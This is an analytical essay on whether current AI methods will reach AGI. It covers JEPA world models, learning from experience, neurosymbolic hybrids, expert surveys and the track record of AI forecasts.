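Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), which raised $1.03 billion to build world models. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports his view that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but that this will not lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Much of what a child knows, such as how hard to grip a paper cup, rarely appears in writing.

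The obvious remedy is to train a model on video to predict the next frame, as a language model predicts the next token, but there are too many possible frames to give each one a probability. A language model can do this because it has only 100,000 or so possible tokens. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of almost 200,000 numbers. A model that outputs a single best guess instead tends to produce blurry frames. For example, if a ball is equally likely to bounce left or right, the frame with the lowest average squared error shows two half-transparent balls.

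Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one sharp possibility at random. They still have to fill in unpredictable details that hardly matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. AMI Labs therefore wants models to ignore such details and predict an abstract description of what comes next.

### How a JEPA learns

LeCun proposed a design for this in 2022, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the largest video version that Meta had built by then. Training starts with a video clip, which the software cuts into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long. It hides some of the blocks. An encoder network turns the visible ones into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe their content. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings and the positions of the hidden blocks,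 and predicts the hidden blocks' embeddings. The loss is

| *P*(*E*(*x*), *m*) − *Ē*(*y*) |

where *x* is the clip with blocks missing, *y* is the whole clip, *m* gives the positions of the missing blocks, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor. *Ē* is a second copy of the encoder, which supplies the correct answers.

The model can reach zero loss without learning anything if the encoder gives every input the same embedding, because the predictor is then always right. To prevent this collapse, gradient descent changes only *E* and *P*. The weights of the copy *Ē* are a slowly changing average of the encoder's past weights, so training cannot lower the loss by moving the answers towards the predictions. This works in practice, but the formula does not rule out a collapse.

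*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) guards against identical embeddings more directly. It adds a penalty that grows as a batch of embeddings departs from a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. Identical embeddings would all lie at a single point, so they would incur a large penalty.

They also found a subtler failure, in which the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot arm, making the model useless for planning. This happened with robot videos from many different rooms, where the background is the easiest thing to predict because it does not move. They fixed it by adding a task that required the model to infer, from two successive embeddings, which action led from one to the other. The model cannot do this without representing the arm. An abstract prediction target therefore does not guarantee that a model keeps the details that matter, and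 in this case people had to diagnose the problem.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and records of how the arm moved. This second model, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts how a scene's embedding will change if the arm makes a given movement.

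To plan, the robot needs a picture of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each and keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal's embedding. It samples new movements similar to these and repeats the process ten times. The arm then makes the best movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

The researchers tested the model in two labs that did not appear in its training data. In one of them they compared it with Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they adapted for planning:

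| Task | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the differences on the cup are too large to be luck. Cosmos had seven billion weights and had trained on 20 million hours of video, so the JEPA model did better with much less of both. It also planned each movement in 16 seconds, while Cosmos took four minutes, a speedup that *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, puts at about 15 times. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many candidates in that time, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. Some of Cosmos's failures may have come from evaluating fewer candidates rather than from predicting physics less accurately.

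People did part of the planning for V-JEPA 2-AC. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied three pictures showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. They also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. Planning further ahead without such help is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans.

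### What AMI Labs and Meta showed in 2026

AMI Labs had no research results of its own when it announced its funding, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) points out that even afterwards, most papers by the company's staff came from their work for earlier employers such as Meta. One exception is H-JEPA, which researchers at AMI Labs and several universities published in October. It deals with the problem of long plans.

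H-JEPA plans much as a person crossing a city does, choosing a route before thinking about each footstep. It stacks several JEPA models, each predicting in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a coarse path to the goal, and the first state on that path becomes the target for the level below. Each level sets a target for the next in the same way, down to individual movements.

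In simulation, a four-legged robot crossed a maze 18% of the time with a single-level model and 73% of the time with a three-level model, which also needed less computation for planning. No one specified what the higher levels should leave out, but they kept the robot's position and lost most of the detail about its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead.

Zhang and colleagues also compared H-JEPA with a model that planned at several timescales but used the same embeddings at every level. With the same data, code and training settings, this model reached little more than half of H-JEPA's success rate in the maze. Learning a more abstract description at each level therefore helped there, beyond the benefit of planning at several timescales. The more abstract descriptions made little difference in two of the other three simulated tasks. Adding a fourth level lowered success in the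 maze to 63%. The team tested plans for real robots only by comparing the planned arm movements with those of a human operator, and no robot carried out the plans.

Meta continued the same line of work after LeCun left. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models with 22 million to eight billion weights on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The prediction error followed

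*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*<sup>α − γ ln *C*</sup> + *E*

where *C* is the training compute and *E* is the error that remains however much compute one uses. It resembles the scaling laws for language models, except that the ln *C* in the exponent lets the rate of improvement change with scale. Lower prediction error also went with more successful planning. Among the models tested on a real arm, only those with at least two billion weights reliably kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often dropped it. The models also worked from a single picture of the final state, without the intermediate pictures that V-JEPA 2-AC had needed.

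The strongest recent evidence for LeCun's design is that it improves with scale, as current methods do. It is also less of a break with those methods than you would think from the public argument, because it keeps transformers and gradient descent and changes what the network has to predict. But it has not been tested to the same extent. In simulation, tasks that involve handling objects became feasible at about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the upper figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

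### Training an agent inside a learned world

A robot with a world model can search for a good action each time it moves, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. It can also practise inside the model beforehand. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern form of such practice to Ha and Schmidhuber, who showed in 2018 that an agent could learn entirely within simulations generated by a neural network.

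*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the real game during training. Hafner's team first trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's key presses and mouse movements. They then trained the agent to imitate the players. Finally, the agent practised by RL inside the world model, which predicted the result of each action and estimated its reward.

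The test was to find a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 actions and a long chain of tools. The agent made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its attempts, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond without practising in the game. The world model also needed records of key presses and mouse movements for only a small part of the footage, which matters because most internet video has no record of actions.

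The setting was still narrow. Minecraft has simple physics, and the researchers tested the agent in the same game that all the recordings came from. Human players had already shown each step towards a diamond, so the agent had to carry out a known strategy more reliably rather than find a new one. The world model's memory covered only about ten seconds, so it could lose information about what lay behind the player.

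Simulators became broader in 2026. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a model that learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people. Because such video contains no motor commands, the model infers a "latent action", a compact code for whatever changed between two frames. Further training connects these codes to a particular robot's controls. Researchers can use DreamDojo to test a robot's control program or to plan. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) turns ordinary video into simulated scenes for robots. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) presents a model that shows what would follow from an action described in words. Waymo has built a simulator on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to create driving situations that its cars almost never encounter.

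These announcements give better evidence of what the simulators can generate than of how much an agent gains from them. DreamDojo runs stably for over a minute at ten frames a second. That is more than 600 predictions in a row, so even rare physical mistakes add up. RL makes these mistakes more harmful because it rewards whatever works in the simulation. If the simulated gripper can pull a cup through a table, the agent may learn to do so. Testing the agent on a real robot reveals the problem but requires the slow experiments that the simulator was meant to replace.

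### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, is betting on learning by trial and error. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which argues that human data can improve AI only up to a point. They predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from the results of their own actions, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel that provided a convenient shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source, Folha de Pernambuco reports in *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*.

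Silver and Sutton also worry that a model that imitates human reasoning will inherit human errors. Their concern is similar to the abstraction barrier argument, but they think a system can overcome the limit if it makes predictions, acts, and observes where the predictions fail.

AlphaZero is the model case for learning from trial and error, and Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) calls it the main reference for Silver's current project. It learned without human games. In each position, a network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores hundreds of continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggestions resemble the search's choices and its estimates match the result, which improves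 the next search.

Silver's team had tested the value of human data in 2017 with an earlier program called AlphaGo Zero. They trained one network to imitate expert Go players and another with the same design through self-play. The imitation network predicted expert moves better, but the self-play network played better within 24 hours. This rare comparison at equal scale favours learning from experience, but it did not include a network that started with imitation and continued with self-play, which is closer to how labs train language models today.

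Go has a perfect simulator and a clear score, which most jobs lack. It also gives a self-taught program an opponent of its own strength at every stage. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If each attempt at a real task took a day, 1,000 robots would need 120 years to make 44 million attempts.

Early successes are also hard to get by trial and error alone. A game of Go produces a winner even when both sides play at random, but an agent typing at random would almost never write a working program. If only one 20-token program solved a task, an agent choosing at random from 100,000 possible tokens would find it on average once in 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. Pretraining on human text makes early successes likely enough for RL to reinforce. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that is one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, began with about 100,000 human proofs before it generated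 100 million of its own.

For open-ended tasks, Silver and Sutton propose rewards that come from measurements of the world. An agent that helps someone get fit could learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the person could change which measurements it uses if they disliked the results. This approach avoids relying on a human judge who cannot recognise a good new idea, but it does not help much when the important result takes years to arrive. They suggest using world models to predict such consequences, but those models would have to be accurate over years, and DreamDojo's simulations last little more than a minute.

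Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that three of its new leaders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Silver has published a statement of the company's aims, but press coverage describes its funding and staff rather than any experiments. The evidence for its approach still comes from games and mathematics.

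### Joining observation with action

A model that only watches cannot easily tell what its own actions would cause, and an agent that learns only by acting needs very many attempts. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed combining the two ways of learning in *Why AI Systems Don't Learn and What to Do About It* (March 2026). In their design, System A learns by observation, as a JEPA does, and System B learns by acting. System M decides when to watch, when to act and what to learn from.

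Learning from observation and learning from action would help each other. Observation gives the agent a compact description of the world and predictions to plan with, so it wastes fewer attempts. Action produces data that observation can't provide, much as a baby experiments by dropping a spoon repeatedly. Dupoux and colleagues also suggest imitating evolution, with an outer process that finds good starting conditions for the learning each agent does in its lifetime.

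V-JEPA 2 already has a simple form of the first two parts, since it trained on a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. Its researchers decided when each stage began, and the encoder learned nothing from the robot data. Developers of language models likewise decide when pretraining ends and RL begins. System M, the least developed part of the proposal, would leave that decision to the model. The paper outlines a research programme and does not report a trained system.

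### Adding explicit rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks learn well from examples but have trouble with rules that hold for every possible value, and that neither more video nor more practice will fix this. In a classic demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that end in 0. When given a number that ends in 1, the network still put a 0 at the end, because that part of it had been trained only to output 0. A one-line program can copy any number. Marcus therefore argues for neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

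Timothy Duggan, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues at Tufts University tested such a hybrid in *The Price Is Not Right* (2026). A simulated robot had to solve the Tower of Hanoi with three blocks. The hybrid chose its moves with a symbolic planner and carried them out with learned skills. It succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best purely neural robot model. With four blocks, which none of the systems had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never did. Training the hybrid also took about a hundredth as much energy as training the neural models.

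The Tower of Hanoi suits a symbolic planner because a few exact rules describe the whole puzzle. Nobody has written such rules for tidying a kitchen or negotiating a contract. Hybrid systems have also become common since Marcus began arguing for them. A language model uses explicit symbols when it writes a program or checks a proof in Lean, and Marcus counts the success of such systems as support for his view. That is reasonable, but it means that tools around the model can supply much of what he asks for. There is no comparable evidence for the stronger claim that symbols must be part of the model itself.

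### What language models already learn about the world

The most common reply to LeCun is that predicting text also produces world models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, its predicted moves changed to match. But predicting a sequence well does not always produce a world model. In the orbital experiment by Vafa and colleagues, a transformer predicted planets' paths without learning Newton's law.

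In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that language models contain some such structure, but object that their training does not force it to be consistent. They invented a game called FLUX and described its rules in ordinary language. Language models that played from text descriptions won 11% of their games, often because they lost track of the position or chose illegal moves. RL agents won 79%, but they had trained on the game and received its exact state from a simulator. The comparison shows that practice and an accurate state help, but not how much each contributes. A model with access to code could also write the simulator itself, much as GPT-6 Astra built a model of moving patrols in ARC-AGI-3.

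The categories are also merging. Atlas is a transformer trained on text, images, video and 3D scenes together. Runway's *Praxis-1* turns a network pretrained on video into a controller for real robots, and Claude Fable 5.2 beats most specialised systems on a test with simulated robots. In the other direction, Assran and colleagues connected the V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model. The combination, with about eight billion weights, scored highest among models of its size on several video question-answering tests. Sutton himself credits language models with roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital.

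VL-JEPA, which LeCun and colleagues published in December 2025, answers questions about images and video by predicting the embedding of the answer instead of its words. With 1.6 billion weights, it performed about as well as the best conventional models with two billion, LeMagIT reports. The paper also comes close to testing LeCun's objective on its own, by comparing it with word prediction using the same vision encoder and training data. The JEPA version did better with half as many trainable weights. That is good evidence that predicting embeddings can be more efficient for understanding pictures. It provides little evidence about mathematics, programming or long-term planning, where no JEPA model has competed with the leading language models. Nobody has published a general agent trained from experience alone with as much compute as a frontier model.

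## Expert surveys, past predictions and forecasts of new breakthroughs

No experiment has yet compared current methods with their possible replacements at full scale, so many people rely on what AI researchers expect. The weight these opinions deserve depends on the exact questions the researchers were asked and on how earlier predictions turned out.

### The 76% who doubt that scaling will be enough

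The most quoted figure is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It comes from a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 along with a report by 24 researchers.

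The wording leaves unclear what counts as scaling. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes it as adding computing power and data to current models. On that reading, someone who expects AGI from today's models plus continual learning would answer "unlikely". The same person might answer "likely" if "current AI approaches" means everything the labs now do, including their work on memory and new training stages. The 76% therefore includes, in unknown proportions, people who think current methods need extending and people who think a new paradigm is needed. The same answer can also cover different degrees of doubt. For example, Paul Christiano's estimate of a more than 10% chance of AGI without new ideas is compatible with calling it unlikely.

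According to AAAI (2025), 67% of the respondents were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Company leaders have a financial interest in the claim that scaling works, but academics have an interest too, because few of them can afford to train a frontier model and their own research matters more if AGI needs new ideas. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

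Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of respondents also did not think neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence. About 62% thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. These answers are weaker evidence against current methods than they seem, because those methods already include symbolic tools.

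The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses the panel identified: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world. Large groups already work on all of these, so many of the solutions could be extensions of current methods.

Researchers have misjudged the most promising method before. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from a few years earlier that asked experts which research approaches would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. More of them chose cognitive science than neural networks or large datasets, just as deep learning was starting to win competitions.

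### When experts expect AGI

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), when GPT-4 was new and reasoning models did not exist. They asked when AI would reach certain capabilities, not which methods would get it there. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines could do every task better than people. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance* gives a 10% chance of full automation of labour by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

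These two dates are 69 years apart but should be close together, because machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the gap to the time companies need to adopt new technology. But respondents were told to consider when automation would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it. Such a large gap between dates for nearly the same achievement suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. The date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task had also moved from 2060 to 2047 within one year.

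The survey's organisers did take care over who answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that they wrote to every author they could reach from a set of leading publications, did not reveal the topic in the invitation and paid people to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because they say it treats researchers as if they could see the future. Their own survey, of 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, asked about hopes and worries instead. They cite sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people slightly further from it.

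*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a newer survey that also concentrates on dates, reports answers from April and May 2026. The experts estimated when most of their panel would agree that AGI exists. Under the survey's strict definition, an AGI must outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the same calculation gives 20% by 2039.

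Sarma and colleagues mention research which found that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The forecast was 24 years in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. The two surveys used different panels and definitions, so the match may be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if people were guessing.

The median expert on the 2026 panel also expected that by the end of the year the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks of 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still running. The experts did not expect eight hours until 2030, but the METR-based estimate that Ramez Naam used later in 2026 already implies nearly nine hours for OpenAI's agents. They underestimated the pace of progress even a few months ahead, but they may still be right about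 AGI, since software tasks are a small part of it.

### Why people with the same evidence disagree

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. The RAND study itself defines "high-level machine intelligence" inconsistently, in one place as outperforming people at every task and in another as doing most professions about as well as a typical person. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, under human direction.) But Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

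They trace the dispute about methods to two questions that people often treat as one: whether scaling laws will keep holding at larger scales, and whether the resulting abilities would amount to general intelligence if they do. Someone can accept every published scaling curve and still answer no to the second question. A more pessimistic view is that current systems also can't invent the architecture that would replace them, so people would have to invent it. AI's growing share of AI research is evidence against this view only if it includes choosing new research directions, where models are still weak.

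Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. The case for current methods will be much stronger if such models do well on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks, while the case for a new architecture will be much stronger if they stay brittle. But there is no agreed test for telling real generalisation from a clever combination of familiar cases. Sceptics can therefore attribute a success to familiar cases, and supporters of scaling can still attribute a failure to insufficient compute.

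In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. Many with low estimates argued that such a proof would need deep new concepts, which current AI could not produce. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, showed that the low forecasts were wrong about what AI could do. Their argument still holds in a weaker form, because the proof appears to combine existing methods.

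### What Hassabis, Altman and Marcus expect

Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more big breakthroughs". His examples, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, are continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of long inputs, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Each could be added to a model that keeps the transformer and gradient descent. He also expects AGI around 2030, give or take a year, so he evidently thinks the breakthroughs will come soon.

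In March 2026 Sam Altman said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". He expected it to bring as large a gain as transformers had brought over LSTMs, the networks that handled most language tasks before 2017. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus presents this as a retreat, because Altman had claimed 14 months earlier to know how to build AGI. But the two statements are compatible, since an engineer can know how to reach a goal and still expect to find a much better way. In the remark Marcus quotes, Altman describes a large gain that somebody could find, but does not say that AGI depends on it.

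Marcus also correctly counts Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun among those who no longer believe in pure scaling, but they want different changes. Hassabis names improvements that all the large labs are pursuing, Sutskever wants a better principle of learning, and LeCun wants models that don't work by predicting words. Few people now defend pure scaling, so a long list of critics is weak evidence for any particular replacement.

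Researchers can doubt language models and still think human-level AI could be fairly close. Sarma and colleagues quote one such skeptic, LeCun, who estimated in 2024 that it would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer.

### Old lists of missing ingredients

Critics of deep learning have published lists of what it lacked, and some are now old enough to check. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2017) called for machines with an early grasp of physics and psychology that could quickly build causal models out of reusable parts. In one of their examples, a DeepMind program had practised the video game Frostbite for about 924 hours and still played far worse than a person with two hours of practice.

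In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for huge amounts of data and answers that could not be fully trusted. Stuart Russell named four conceptual breakthroughs that had yet to happen in *Human Compatible* (2019): language with common sense, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, discovering useful high-level actions, and managing one's own thinking. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun asked how machines could learn about the world mainly by watching it, reason in a way that gradient descent can train, and plan at several levels of detail.

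The table merges items that overlap. "Scale" means mainly larger pretraining, and "extension" covers RL, long reasoning, tools and stored notes.

| Missing ingredient | Listed by | State in December 2026 | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physics | Lake | Models know that dishes break, but hardly ever get one into a dishwasher | Scale, in part |
| Understanding other people | Lake | Good in conversation, but agents miss things that a client would want to know | Scale, in part |
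| Building new wholes from known parts | Lake, Marcus | Models write long programs and nest skills more deeply than they practised | Extension |
| Cause and effect | Lake, Marcus | Models find out by experiment how an unfamiliar game works, but can misread their own experiments | Extension, in part |
| Learning a new task quickly | Lake | The best models need fewer actions than most people to learn new puzzle games | Extension |
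| Training on little data | Marcus | Pretraining still takes trillions of words | Nothing yet |
| Transfer to different problems | Marcus | Broad, but weak where a problem needs a new kind of strategy | Scale, in part |
| Language, common sense and open-ended inference | Marcus, Russell | Largely solved for text | Scale |
| Using knowledge that people already have | Marcus | People can state facts and rules in ordinary words | Scale |
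| Transparency | Marcus | Nobody can fully explain why a network gives a particular answer | Nothing yet |
| Coping with a changing world | Marcus | Notes and searches help, but the weights stay frozen | Extension, in part |
| Answers and systems that engineers can trust | Marcus | OpenAI's agents fail at about half of research tasks that take a person two to four hours | Extension, in part |
| Building up concepts and theories | Russell | Famous proofs from known ideas, but no new concept in wide use | Nothing yet |
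| High-level actions and plans | Russell, LeCun | Software projects of about a week, with frequent errors | Extension, in part |
| Managing one's own thinking | Russell | Models check and revise long reasoning, but often keep their first approach | Extension, in part |
| Learning about the world by watching | LeCun | Works for robot arms and simulations, with little compute | Nothing yet at scale |
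| Reasoning that gradient descent can train | LeCun | RL-trained reasoning solves open mathematical problems | Extension |

Scale supplied two of the 17 items and part of three more. Extensions supplied three and part of another five, and four are still missing. Some entries are debatable, particularly because labs improved pretraining and added extensions at the same time. Even so, the critics were right that larger pretrained models would not be enough, though they were often wrong about how hard this would be to fix. Three of the four missing items concern learning: learning from little data, learning by watching, and accumulating new concepts.

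A specific failure is easier to check than a general diagnosis. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus described a system that labelled an apple as an iPod because someone had attached a piece of paper with that word on it. Developers can fix such an error with more data or a better image model. Marcus made a more general claim in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), where he saw "no hope" of robust intelligence without first developing deep understanding. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2020, but Marcus can answer that they are still not robust. That may be true, but no result could refute the claim without an agreed level of reliability.

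### Forecasts that came too early

Optimists have a long record of failed predictions too. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, told a prospective funder that ten people could make a significant advance in two months. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the advance was to be in machines' use of language, self-improvement and creativity. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

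In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation of why this did not happen. He had based his picture of the profession on one former student, who interpreted scans and never talked to anyone, and had overlooked that cheaper readings would lead hospitals to perform more scans. About 100 AI systems for reading scans now have US federal approval, so the technical part of his forecast was much more accurate than his conclusion about jobs.

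Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026), sees the same pattern today. People who predicted that AI would improve very quickly have been right, but the economic growth and job losses many expected have not arrived. Besides companies being slow to reorganise, one possible reason is that the abilities AI still lacks matter more at work than in tests. If so, the slow economic effects are indirect evidence that something important is still missing.

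### Eighteen months of forecasts that came too late

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though slightly, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

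The errors were sometimes large. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed that figure by July. Todd had suggested models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% in September.

Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and models reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where models scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. These forecasters did fairly well for one year, so much of the surprise that Todd describes probably came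 in 2026. Of the 69 forecasts in the annual State of AI Report from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

Most of the quantities Todd scored, such as revenue and test results, do not show whether AGI needs a new idea. One of his own predictions is more relevant. In March 2025 he argued that pretraining, RL, test-time compute and scaffolds would all continue to bring gains through 2028, and so far they have. But current methods can keep improving for years at what they already do well and still lack other abilities, such as lasting learning after release.

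### How long the next paradigm might take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander disputed the common inference that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. He asks how far back in the history of AI the wrong turn would be, and how long ago the field last made a discovery of that size. The answer is nine years if the wrong turn was the transformer, and about 16 if it was deep learning.

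He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *a* years will probably last about *a* years more. It assumes that today is a random moment between the last breakthrough and the next. There is then a one-in-four chance that today falls in the last quarter of that interval. If it does, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three quarters of the interval, so no more than three years remain. In general, the chance that the next breakthrough comes within *t* years is

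*P* = *t* / (*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 9, the chance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander points out that many people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will take about three to five years. Needing a new paradigm would therefore not justify ignoring AGI in the near term.

The result depends heavily on which past breakthrough one chooses. Alexander's own list of landmarks gives very different answers:

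| Last discovery of the required size | Years ago | Chance of another within 3 years | Time until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning and test-time compute (2024) | 2 | 60% | 8 months |
| Chatbots trained on human ratings (2022) | 4 | 43% | 16 months |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% | 20 years |

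If Hassabis is right that AGI needs things like better memory, the first two rows may be the best guide. Anyone who thinks the whole tradition of multi-layer networks was a mistake would have to use the last row. The list also reflects hindsight. It omits the 1986 work that popularized backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, and including it would split the longest gap roughly in half.

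The formula also rests on a single observation, the time since the last breakthrough, so its predictions are very uncertain. With *a* = 9, it gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 years and a 10% chance that it will exceed 81. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have found a 25% chance of another landmark within three years. On Alexander's list, the next one came 34 years after 1976. The formula gave about a 21% chance of a wait at least that long, so the case does not refute it, but it does show how wide a range of waits the formula allows.

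Alexander regards the rule as an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI now helps with research. More researchers should shorten the wait, but most of the new ones work on language models, and Alexander himself argues that frontier labs won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling the old one still produces results. That would slow the search for the kind of idea his calculation concerns.

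The next discovery as important as the transformer may not be the one AGI needs. If it had a one-in-three chance of supplying the missing ability, the 25% estimate would fall to about 8%. AGI may also need two breakthroughs, as Hassabis allows. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate that fits the formula, the chance of at least two is about 6% within three years (the square of 25%) and 25% within nine years.

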